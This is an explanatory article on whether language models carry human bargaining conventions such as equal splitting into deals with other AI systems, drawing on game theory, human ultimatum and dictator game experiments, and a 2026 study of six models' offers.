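# Do language models bring human fair-division conventions into bargaining with each other?

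## What would it mean for a language model to import a human bargaining convention?

In bargaining, two parties who would both gain from an agreement decide how to divide that gain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some bargaining as agents. A person or firm, called the principal, gives the model a goal, and the model makes offers and accepts or refuses them. When both principals use models, the models bargain with each other. People who bargain rely on shared habits, mainly splitting the gain equally and meeting in the middle. Models learn from text in which people describe, practise and recommend these habits, so a model might follow them even when no human takes part in the bargaining.

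Suppose two agents have $100 to divide and cannot communicate. Each writes down a claim. If the claims add up to no more than $100, each agent gets what it claimed; otherwise both get nothing. Economists call this the Nash demand game. Say the first agent claims $70 and the second $30. Neither can do better by changing its claim alone, because a higher claim would leave it with nothing and a lower one would get it less. A pair of choices like this, each the best reply to the other, is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning holds for $50 and $50, for $99 and $1, and for every other pair that adds up to exactly $100, so there are 101 equilibria in whole dollars. A self-interested agent should claim whatever the other leaves, but it can't work out how much that will be from self-interest alone.

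The $100 here is a surplus, the gain that a deal creates and the parties must divide. In a sale, the surplus is the buyer's reservation price (the most they would pay) minus the seller's (the least they would accept). If a seller will take no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100, the surplus is $40, and a price of $80 splits it equally. Splitting the difference means settling halfway between the last two offers, which can divide the surplus unequally. If the seller last asked for $96 and the buyer last offered $84, the halfway price is $90, which gives the seller $30 of the surplus and the buyer $10.

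### Focal points and conventions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reports putting the $100 problem to 40 people, 36 of whom claimed $50. He attributed this to $50 being a focal point, an option that stands out to all parties, so that each expects the others to choose it. An option can stand out for reasons unrelated to fairness. When Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City with no place agreed, most picked Grand Central Station. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that when a game has several equilibria, anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can lead the players to expect it, and each then does best by playing it too.

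*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a salience function S, which gives each equilibrium e a score S(e) of zero or more. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. Two players are sure to coordinate on it only if they have the same function and break ties in the same way, and the rules of the game don't guarantee either. For example, suppose two players win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries on average, but people do better because they tend to choose numbers such as 1, 50 or 100. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's function is highest at the same equilibrium as a person's, or as another model's.

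All of this concerns parties who cannot talk, but most bargaining agents can. Schelling thought that focal points shape open bargaining too, since each side still has to judge where the other will stop conceding. A negotiator who lowers a demand from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who lowers it to 49 seems likely to keep conceding. He argued this by analogy and from everyday observation. A later experiment, described in a research highlight from the American Economic Association, had mixed results. Many pairs fought over the most valuable item until one side gave way just before the deadline.

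A focal point can settle a single encounter, while a convention is a solution that a whole group keeps using. David Lewis's 1969 account of convention is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his conditions, and driving on the right meets them all. In some recurring situation, everyone conforms to a regularity and expects everyone else to conform. They have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each prefers that all conform, provided that nearly all do. Each would also have preferred to follow some incompatible regularity if nearly everyone had followed that one instead. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

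Equal division fits Lewis's account less well. Parties who divide money want opposite things, even if both prefer a deal to no deal, so they do not clearly meet his condition of similar preferences. An equal split is also less arbitrary than driving on the right, because no other division treats the two parties alike. Neither point rules out calling equal division a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf drop the condition that everyone must prefer general conformity, and that Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, measured by how likely an outcome was to emerge. Tyler Burge objected to Lewis with the example of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak by convention, although none of them knows of an alternative. On that view,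 nobody has to establish that a model "knows" it could have divided 60–40 before calling its habit conventional.

Conventions can also be very unequal. In a game that Myerson uses to illustrate ownership, two people find an object worth 9 to either of them. If both claim it, each loses 1. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Letting the recognised owner claim the object is a workable rule, but it gives the other party nothing every time. A fair-division convention is therefore a narrower kind of convention. It is a rule for dividing something, such as half each, that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it. A language model imports such a convention when it applies a rule learned from human text or human feedback to its dealings with other machines.

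### What self-interest predicts in the other standard games

Researchers who study division use three more games besides the Nash demand game, and in each of them self-interest does pick an answer.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other has no say. A self-interested dictator keeps everything, so a dictator who shares must have some other motive, and it cannot be to secure a deal.

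In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Economists solve the game by starting with the responder's choice. A responder offered $1 accepts because the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. The responder could threaten to refuse anything under half, and a proposer who believed the threat would offer half, but the standard solution, subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes threats that a player would lose by carrying out. People do carry out such threats, and human proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, as Araujo and Uhlig (2026) note in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* when setting up their tests of language models.

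In alternating-offers bargaining the parties take turns proposing, and each refusal makes the deal worth less. Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no fixed last round in 1982. Let the sum be worth 1 today and d after one refusal, where d lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for both players. Call x the share that whoever is proposing can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and secures x of a sum that has shrunk to d, which is worth dx. The proposer must therefore offer dx now and can keep 1 − dx. But that is the share x stands for, so x = 1 − dx, and

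x = 1/(1 + d).

The responder gets d/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the first mover keeps 1/1.9 of the sum, about $52.63 out of $100. The responder accepts the other $47.37 at once, because getting $52.63 a round later would be worth only 90 per cent of that, which is also $47.37. With d = 0.99, the split is $50.25 to $49.75. As d approaches 0, delay destroys almost the whole sum and the first mover takes nearly everything, as in the ultimatum game.

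So two patient and entirely selfish players agree on a split within a few dollars of half, even though neither cares about fairness or follows a custom. Anyone who rounds to the nearest ten dollars will record an equal split.

### How a model could acquire the habit

A language model acquires its habits in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across an enormous body of mostly human text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples, usually conversations in which an assistant answers as the developer would like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.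 A model that has been through these later steps is called an aligned model. Developers can also reward a model for outcomes that a computer can check, such as passing a software test or making a profit. A model could pick up equal division from pretraining text, which contains haggling scenes, negotiation advice and a large literature on economic experiments, or from human feedback, since the people who rate answers may favour polite and generous ones. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that human feedback explains why some models in their study offered the other side more than half, but they did not compare any model before and after such training.

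### Why an equal split proves little

Even among humans, an equal split is hard to interpret. Schelling wrote that a 50–50 division of $100 is plausible, but "it may seem so for too many reasons": people may find it fair, it may reflect equal bargaining power, or it may be the obvious place to stop. Economists who test language models face a worse version of this problem. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces it to John Horton's 2023 proposal to use models as simulated participants in economic experiments, which left open what a model's behaviour in such a game is evidence of.

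Symmetry alone can produce an equal split. If a division must waste nothing and treat two identically placed parties identically, each must get half, and a program could work that out without having read anything about human bargaining. Self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself, makes an equal split even weaker evidence of a human convention. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the Nash demand game, its copy will then make the same claim, and $50 is the most both can claim without exceeding the total. Two copies that each claim $50 may be following a convention, but a purely selfish program that took its copy into account would do the same. Cross-play, in which different models bargain with each other, does not have this particular problem.

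Strategy can also produce an even split. In Rubinstein's model the split is close to half, and in one described by the economist Rasmusen it is exactly half. Each side in Rasmusen's model chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises both its share and the risk that talks break down. The side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which evens out the shares. More simply, a proposer in the ultimatum game who thinks the responder will reject low offers has a selfish reason to offer a lot. Araujo and Uhlig read the explanations that language models attached to their offers and found that when the models mentioned fairness, it was most often as a way to get the offer accepted.

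A model may also recognise a textbook game and repeat the published result. Araujo and Uhlig call this "Parrot Mode" and conclude from the models' explanations that it plays little or no role. This evidence is weak because they also warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model arrived at an offer.

### Five tests of importing

The most basic test is whether the model chooses what people choose. The comparison has to cover each condition separately and the whole spread of choices, because averages are a poor guide. The larger of two Llama models (made by Meta) that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered about 92 per cent when it played on its own behalf and about 20 per cent when it advised a person, yet its overall average of 44 per cent looks human.

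The model should also respond to the same cues as people. In one of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax bill of $25 without talking, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. A model that had absorbed the human convention would also move away from an equal split in this case, while one that answers "half" whatever the incomes has learned a simpler rule. Aharon and colleagues caution against assuming that models share the cultural and perceptual background that human focal points depend on, even though the models they tested often coordinated as well as people did.

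The identity of the other party also matters. A model that offers half to people may only be predicting, correctly, that people refuse low offers. To find out, the experimenter has to tell the model that its counterpart is a machine. Araujo and Uhlig had the model divide money with "a person" in some prompts and with "another artificial intelligence model" in others. If the model still offers half to another AI, it seems more likely to be following a general rule for dividing. But no second model took part in their experiment, and telling a model that it faces another AI gives weaker evidence than having it exchange offers with one.

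Games in which following the convention costs money provide a sharper test. Claiming half in the Nash demand game costs nothing if the other side also claims half, but a model that gives half away in the dictator game loses half of its principal's money. Araujo and Uhlig measure the cost in the ultimatum game as the share of the best attainable payoff that a proposer gives up. They assume that a human responder will accept 25 per cent, so a proposer dividing $100 could keep $75. Offering an equal split forgoes $25 of that, or a third. This figure depends heavily on the assumed 25 per cent. If responders insisted on 40 per cent, the same offer would forgo only a sixth.

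Experimenters can also change the payoffs so that the familiar answer earns fewer points. In one version of the ultimatum game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the players divide 100 points and the responder receives 40 for rejecting, so accepting an offer of 30 leaves the responder 10 points worse off. However, the same model plays both roles. If it always proposes 50, its copy never receives an offer below 40, and the experiment provides no evidence of how the copy would respond to one.

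The hardest test is to trace the habit to human data. A model could pass all the other tests by arriving independently at a rule that matches the human one. To rule that out, researchers need to show that the habit appears or changes with training. They could compare a base model, trained only on text, with the aligned model made from it, or compare two models that differ only in their training text. A habit already present in the base model would suggest that it came from human writing. If the habit appeared only after training on people's ratings of the model's answers, those people's preferences would be the more likely source, and the model might have learned to give answers that raters like without learning anything about what other bargainers expect.

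## When do people split equally, and why?

People who play the ultimatum game for real money usually offer a little under half, and half is the most common offer. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, in which German participants divided between 4 and 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven offered exactly half. When experienced players played the game a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, only two offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

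In later experiments, offers were closer to half. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, put the average offer slightly above 40 per cent, and Araujo and Uhlig use that figure as the human benchmark for language models. In Falk's tally of 875 offers, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and about 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Large stakes made little difference. When Lisa Cameron had Indonesians divide 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income, 57 per cent of the offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent.

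Responders almost always accept offers in that range, and they refuse more often as the offer shrinks. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that acceptance quickly approaches zero below 20 per cent. Because people refuse low offers so often, proposers earn the most by offering between 40 and 50 per cent. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a human responder will accept 25 per cent, which looks optimistic given these results, so their measure probably overstates what a model loses by offering a person half.

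Economists explain these offers in three main ways. Some people may dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them. They would then share even when nobody can punish them, and they would refuse low offers. Other people may share only because they fear rejection, in which case their offers should fall sharply once the responder can't refuse. Or people may follow a convention, offering half because they think others expect it. If so, the split should change when expectations change, even if the money and the rules stay the same. All three motives can operate in the same game, and fear of rejection can't be the only one, because it doesn't explain why responders reject offers.

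### Taking away the right to refuse

Dictators give less than proposers offer. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis, reports an average gift of about 28 per cent. A re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) mostly confirmed Engel's results, but found that people give less when they can also take money from the other player.

The average gift in the dictator game combines two groups of people. Falk describes an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that compared the dictator and ultimatum games. With real money at stake, the most common gift in the dictator game was nothing, but a smaller cluster of dictators gave about half. When the experimenters asked only hypothetical questions, offers in the dictator game were no lower than in the ultimatum game. Hoffman and colleagues then made sure that dictators knew the experimenter couldn't see what any individual did. About 70 per cent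 gave nothing, and almost nobody gave more than 30 per cent. Some of the generosity in ordinary dictator games therefore seems to come from wanting to look good to the experimenter.

Bolton and Zwick tested fear of rejection with the impunity game, in which the responder can refuse an offer but the proposer keeps their own share regardless. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that self-interest predicts. By contrast, hiding players' choices from the experimenter had little effect on offers in the ordinary ultimatum game. Fear of rejection explains a good part of what proposers offer, but it can't explain the dictators who give half.

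### Which people?

Most of the evidence so far comes from industrial societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in small-scale societies, and Falk reproduces their results. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent in Lamalera, a village in Indonesia. Rejections varied too, even where average offers were similar. Tsimané responders in Bolivia refused none of 70 offers that averaged 37 per cent, while Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea refused 10 of 25 that averaged 38 per cent. Offers also varied within one people, the Hadza of Tanzania, averaging 27 per cent in a small camp and 40 per cent in a big one.

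*Social preferences across different populations* pools results from the dictator and ultimatum games. It describes studies in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both. Dictators' offers can't be rejected, so fear of rejection can't explain the whole difference.

The differences are smaller among city dwellers. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. In the first round, the most common offer in all four cities was half. By the tenth, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but had dropped to 40 per cent in Jerusalem and between 40 and 45 in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept any given offer up to 60 per cent, followed by those in Tokyo. Proposers seem to have started from a shared idea of the right offer and then learned what local responders would accept.

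### Dislike of inequality

Refusing money is harder to explain than offering it. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explain it by assuming that some people lose satisfaction whenever their payoff differs from the other player's. With two players, the utility of player 1, who receives x₁ while the other receives x₂, is

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

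Here α is the weight player 1 puts on being behind, and β is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. For a purely selfish person, both weights are zero.

Take a responder with α = 1 who receives an offer of s dollars out of $100. The proposer would keep 100 − s, so accepting leaves the responder 100 − 2s behind. Accepting is worth

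s − (100 − 2s) = 3s − 100,

while refusing is worth zero, because both players then get nothing and are equal. An offer of $40 is worth 20 to this responder, who accepts it. An offer of $30 is worth −10, and the responder would rather have nothing. The break-even point is $33.33, so this responder refuses anything below a third.

For other weights, the lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α). This share rises as α grows but always stays below half, so the theory predicts that nobody refuses an equal split. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* pools 85 estimates of these weights and finds an average α of 0.426. A responder with that weight would refuse offers below about 23 per cent.

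The theory can explain near-equal offers even from proposers who don't care about fairness. Giving away a dollar costs the proposer a dollar and narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β to the proposer. A proposer with β above one half therefore wants to share equally. One with a lower β wants to keep as much as possible and, if they know the responder's α, offers the lowest share the responder will accept. When α is high, that share is close to half, so a selfish proposer offers nearly as much as one who dislikes being ahead.

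The same formula predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, depending on whether their β is above or below one half, but many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' dislike of being ahead must grow faster than the gap itself, which their formula doesn't allow.

The theory explains behavior better when proposers compete. Prasnikar and Roth had nine proposers each make an offer out of $10 to a single responder, who could accept or refuse only the best one. The average offer started at $8.90 and soon approached the full $10. Fehr and Schmidt argue that no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, so even someone who hates inequality bids as aggressively as a selfish player to avoid being one of the losers.

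A more serious problem for formulas that contain only payoffs is that people care about how a division came about. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, point out that responders are more likely to accept a 9–1 split if chance produced it, or if the rules forced the proposer to make an unfair offer. The payoffs are the same in each case, so these formulas would predict the same response.

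Van Damme and colleagues also recall a little-known second game from the 1982 paper. One player sorts five black chips and nine white ones into two piles, and the other chooses a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the divider, while black chips are worth 2 and white ones 1 to the chooser. A selfish divider separates the colours, expecting the chooser to take the black pile for 10 and leave the divider 18. The chooser could instead take the white pile, losing 1 and cutting the divider's payoff to 10. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that anyone with an α above one seventh would do that. Yet the selfish prediction was much more accurate in this game than in the ultimatum game. Van Damme and colleagues suggest that players see the unfairness at once in the ultimatum game but have to do some calculation to notice it here.

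### What each side expects the other to accept

In Schelling's account of open bargaining, talks can end at an equal split simply because each side expects the other to insist on half. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) call this "soft" leverage. A bargainer who holds out for half cannot enforce the demand, and it is credible only as long as the other side also thinks talks should end there.

On this account, different expectations could support a very different split. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe a thought experiment. Someone divides money many times with opponents who always concede 80 per cent, not knowing that these opponents work for the experimenter. You then play one Nash demand game with this person, and both of you know their record. They will almost certainly claim 80 per cent, so claiming more than 20 per cent is very risky for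 you, and you would concede even if you thought the division outrageous.

What counts as equal can also depend on what each side put in. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the ultimatum game, and players paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and offers clustered around a third, roughly the responder's share of what the two had paid. Güth and Kocher suspect that half is the most common offer in the standard game partly because the money is a windfall, to which neither player has contributed more than the other.

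### Equal chances or equal money?

Roth and colleagues designed a series of experiments in which two kinds of equality conflict. Two players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning that player's own prize. If they can't agree in time, both get nothing. Suppose one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5. Splitting the tickets 50–50 gives them equal chances of winning, but the first player can expect $10 on average and the second only $2.50. To equalise the expected money, the $20 player must take 20 tickets and the $5 player 80, which gives each an average of $4.

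The lottery also lets experimenters test bargaining theory without knowing how much each player values an extra dollar. A player can only win the prize or not. If winning counts as 1 and not winning as 0, then 40 tickets are worth 0.4, whatever the prize. Standard theories use only these values, so they predict that players will reach the same agreements whether or not they know each other's prizes.

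In the first experiment, which Roth and Malouf published in 1979, players who knew only their own prize split the lottery tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, agreements moved strongly towards equal expected winnings, with more tickets going to the player with the smaller prize.

Players who know both money prizes may depart from equal chances for tactical reasons, since they have an extra argument to use. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1980), in *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining*, tested this by stating the prizes in chips. Some players learned how many chips their opponent could win but not what those chips were worth in money. A player with fewer chips could still argue for more lottery tickets, just as a player with less money could. But the argument didn't work, and agreements stayed near 50–50, which Roth and his colleagues had not expected. Evidently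 people see a difference in money, but not in chips, as a reason to depart from equal chances. The result fits a convention about what counts as a fair comparison, but it also fits a simple dislike of having less money.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what players knew when one could win $20 and the other $5. According to Roth and Schoumaker's summary, the split depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. This makes sense because that player gains from equal money but can hardly press for it without knowing that the other prize is bigger. Agreements clustered around equal chances and equal money. Disagreements were more common when players weren't sure what their opponents knew.

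None of this proves that expectations decide the outcome, so Roth and Schoumaker manipulated them directly. Thirty students played 25 games each, with prizes of $40 for one player and $10 for the other. In one group, students played the first 15 games against a computer program without knowing it. The program pushed for equal expected money, which meant 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player. In a second group, the program pushed for a 50–50 split of the tickets. A third group played each other throughout. From game 16 on, everyone played real people from their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

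By then all three groups were playing the same game. When players reached agreement, the $40 players got an average of 27 per cent of the tickets in the group trained on equal money, 43 per cent in the untrained group, and just under 50 per cent in the group trained on equal chances. These averages did not move significantly closer together over the remaining ten games. The equal-chances group followed its rule more consistently, splitting the tickets exactly 50–50 in 32 of its 41 agreements. In the equal-money group, five of the 41 agreements were 50–50 despite the training.

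This experiment is the best evidence here that people sometimes divide by convention. Players in every group had reason to fear rejection, but the demands they expected from others depended on their earlier experience. With only ten students per group and ten games after the training, the experiment can't show how long such a convention would last. It does suggest that people already lean towards equal chances, since the untrained group ended up much nearer 50–50 than 20–80.

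Bargainers' expectations can also fail to match. In *Fairness and risk in ultimatum bargaining*, Hyndman and Walker (2022) had people play the ultimatum game over lottery tickets for a prize that only one of them could win. Compared with games over money, proposers offered a smaller share and responders held out for a larger one. Hyndman and Walker suggest that proposers may have misjudged what responders wanted.

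### What would a model have to copy?

A model that offered 45 per cent every time would fall within the usual human range, but it wouldn't behave much like a group of people. Human offers cluster at half and become less common towards 20 per cent, and human responders sometimes give up money to reject an offer. To reproduce both patterns, a model would have to vary its offers or play different characters, and it would sometimes have to turn down real gains for its principal.

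A model that follows human conventions would also have to react to instructions and experience, as people do. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had players divide 100 pence in a two-round game. If the responder refused the first offer, the sum shrank to 25 pence and the responder made the last offer. A self-interested proposer would therefore open with about 25 pence. The most common opening offer was 50 pence at first, but 25 once people who had been responders became proposers. However, the written instructions included a request, in capital letters, that players maximise their winnings. Güth and Tietz ran two-round games in which refusing the first offer destroyed either 90 or 10 per cent of the money. Self-interested proposers would offer about 10 per cent in the harsh version and 90 in the mild one. After players swapped roles, the average offer rose from 24 to 33 per cent in the harsh version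 and from 30 to 41 in the mild one, so experience moved offers towards half in both. Researchers may therefore need to compare a model prompted to maximise profit with people who received the same instruction.

A model told "you have $100 to divide" receives no money, so it is more like the people who answered Forsythe's hypothetical questions than those who played for cash. If it gives as much in the dictator game as in the ultimatum game, it may be reproducing what people say they would do rather than what they do when paid. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen, since an average offer of 26 per cent would seem stingy in Pittsburgh but ordinary among the Machiguenga.

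## Do models offer each other half in simple division games?

Some language models offer another AI half of a small sum, but much less consistently than people do. The most detailed evidence comes from ultimatum game experiments that Araujo and Uhlig reported in January 2026. Two of the six models tested offered another AI about half of $10 but only about 5 per cent of $10,000.

The six models were GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemma 3 from Google, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two Llama models. Most are small or old. The smaller Llama has 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023, has 7 billion. Gemma has 27 billion, the DeepSeek model 32 billion, and the larger Llama 70 billion. Araujo and Uhlig reached GPT-5 mini over the internet and ran the other five on a laptop.

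Each model proposed a division of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. It either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or an AI, which made 16 conditions. The AI responder was only described in the prompt, and no second model took part. Araujo and Uhlig repeated each condition 100 times in the early runs, then cut this to 50 because the answers varied so little. Each repetition started in a new conversation.

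### Which models offer another AI half?

Araujo and Uhlig report average offers, which they estimate by fitting a formula to all of a model's answers at once, but they do not list the most common offers. In one of their formulas, no model's estimated offer to another AI is half when the sum is $10: the estimates are 7 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 19 for Gemma, 37 for DeepSeek, 61 for Mistral, 71 for the smaller Llama and 102 for the larger one. An actual offer cannot exceed 100 per cent, but a straight line fitted to data can overshoot.

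That conclusion depends on the formula's assumption that higher stakes change a model's offers by the same amount whoever is playing, which is badly wrong for some models. When Araujo and Uhlig drop the assumption, the formula explains 89 per cent of the variation in Gemma's offers, up from 40 per cent. Gemma's estimated offer to another AI at $10 becomes exactly 50 per cent, and DeepSeek's becomes 54. The table gives the estimates from the better formulas for models playing on their own behalf, as percentages of the sum.

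| Model | Offer to an AI, $10 | Offer to an AI, $10,000 | Offer to a person, $10 | Offer to a person, $10,000 | Least it would accept from an AI, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 6 | 17 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 5 | 11 | 29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 54 | 6 | 50 | 50 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 48 | 78 | 57 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 32 | 81 | 84 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | over 100 | over 100 | 32 | 2 |

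Even these figures come from fitted straight lines, so they can miss what a model offered at a given stake. Suppose a model offered 50 per cent at $10 and $100, and 10 per cent at $1,000 and $10,000. The best-fitting line through these offers starts at 54 per cent at $10 and falls by 16 percentage points with each tenfold rise in the stakes, the same line that Araujo and Uhlig estimate for DeepSeek. Other sets of offers would give the same line, but DeepSeek may well have offered another AI exactly half at the lower stakes.

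Within a single condition, most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time, so each one's average should be close to its most common answer. Compared with these models, Mistral varied more and GPT-5 mini somewhat more. A group of people makes more varied offers than most of the models did.

### How do the stakes and the opponent's label change the offer?

People offer close to half even when the sum is worth months of income. Gemma and DeepSeek offer another AI half of $10, but close to the self-interested amount at $10,000. If they have absorbed a convention of equal division, it seems to apply only to small sums. GPT-5 mini offers less than 10 per cent at every stake. Mistral stays fairly close to half, but the formula explains only 14 per cent of the variation in its offers, so its averages are a poor predictor of any particular offer.

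Higher stakes can also lead a model to recommend giving away a larger share. When Gemma advises a person who is playing against an AI, the estimated share it recommends giving rises from about zero at $10 to 86 per cent, or $8,600, at $10,000. It is hard to think of a human norm or a selfish calculation that would justify such an increase.

Four of the six models offer more on average to a person than to another AI. The difference is 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for the smaller Llama and about 7 each for Mistral and GPT-5 mini. Gemma offers people 24 points less, and the larger Llama shows no clear difference. When DeepSeek plays for itself, it offers a person half at every stake, but its offers to another AI fall sharply as the sum grows. It seems to follow a rule for dealing with people that it only partly applies to machines. It could also be correctly predicting that people reject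 low offers and machines don't.

Human players make a similar distinction. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people in the United States divide 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round.

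Some participants read that the AI was acting for a person, and others that it was acting independently. The gap in earnings was about 15 pence per round in the first case and 16 in the second, so having a human beneficiary made little or no difference. Godazgar and colleagues cannot tell whether people expected the AI to settle for less or thought it deserved less.

This makes it harder to test whether models import human conventions by changing who they think their opponent is. A model that offers half to people and less to machines might be treating equal division as a rule for humans only, which it could have reasoned out independently. But it might also have picked up the human habit of giving machines less. We can't use the 18 per cent to estimate how much less such a model would offer machines in the ultimatum game, because players in the three-player game, unlike those in the ultimatum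 game, can shut someone out altogether.

### Are the very high offers generous, or a mistake?

The larger Llama's offers to another AI are so high that they may be an artefact of the answer template. Araujo and Uhlig asked for every answer as two amounts, "keep" and "distribute", which had to add up to the total. In the template, "distribute" means the amount that goes to the other player, but in the prompt, the model has $10 to distribute between both players. A model that carried over the prompt's meaning would enter $10 under "distribute" and $0 under "keep". Because these amounts add up correctly, Araujo and Uhlig would have recorded an offer of 100 per cent rather than discarding the answer as inconsistent.

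The models also had to explain their offers, and one of Mistral's explanations rules out this mistake in its case. Mistral advised a person playing against an AI to keep $1 and give the AI $9. The stated aim was to make acceptance likely without leaving the person "completely destitute", so the $9 was clearly meant for the AI. Araujo and Uhlig found the same reasoning in a large share of the explanations, namely that rejection is the main danger and a larger offer is safer because the responder's minimum is unknown. They conclude that the very high offers are real features of the models, but they quote no explanation from either Llama model, including the larger one, which made the most extreme offers.

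The larger Llama's offers are some evidence that it did not always misread the field, since a model that did would give everything away in every condition. When it advised a person instead of playing for itself, it recommended offering only about 20 per cent, although the template was the same and the prompt again referred to $10 "to distribute". Its offers to a person also fell steeply as the stakes rose. It may still have misread the field in some conditions. Another possibility is that a model playing for itself has no use for the money, so it loses nothing by giving it all away and removes any risk of refusal. The explanations would help to decide between these possibilities, and until somebody checks them, the larger Llama's figures should not count as evidence of generosity.

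Other explanations show that a model can use the vocabulary of game theory without understanding the game. Some models called the ultimatum game zero-sum, which it isn't, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Others recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying the other side's last move, in a game with only one move each. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, reasoned correctly that a responder who wants money will accept any positive amount, and offered 1 per cent. DeepSeek once justified an equal split of $10 by saying that it would give both sides an incentive to accept, which is true, but a split of $9 and $1 would also do that if both sides were selfish.

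### What would the models accept, and what do their offers cost?

Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder. Averaged over all conditions, the answers were about 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 10 for the larger Llama, 12 for Gemma, 16 for DeepSeek, 36 for the smaller Llama and 47 for Mistral. Mistral's average minimum was close to half in all four pairings of human and AI players. The smaller Llama said it would refuse anything below half in three of them, but not when it played for itself against another AI.

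The models made these statements in advance about hypothetical offers, and none had to turn down money. If the statements are accurate, most of the models would accept much smaller offers than people would. People start refusing often when offers are still well above 20 per cent, while GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer. A proposer who knew this would have no strategic reason to offer GPT-5 mini half.

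The two sets of answers allow a rough estimate of how much each proposer gives up. Araujo and Uhlig assume that an AI responder will accept the average minimum that the same model named in the same condition. When Gemma plays another AI for $10, it would accept about 19 per cent, so a proposer could keep about 81 per cent. Gemma offers 50 per cent, so it gives up 31 of the 81 percentage points it could have kept, or 38 per cent of them.

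When models play for themselves against an AI, the average loss across all stakes is 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 11 for Mistral, 28 for DeepSeek, 47 for the smaller Llama, 65 for Gemma and 96 for the larger Llama. These averages combine two opposite mistakes: offering more than necessary, and offering too little and getting nothing. Gemma seems to make both. At $10,000 its estimated offer to another AI is 5 per cent, but its estimated minimum is 16, so a copy of it would refuse. Mistral offers about half, but its loss is small because it also demands nearly half, so a proposer facing a copy of it could not keep much more.

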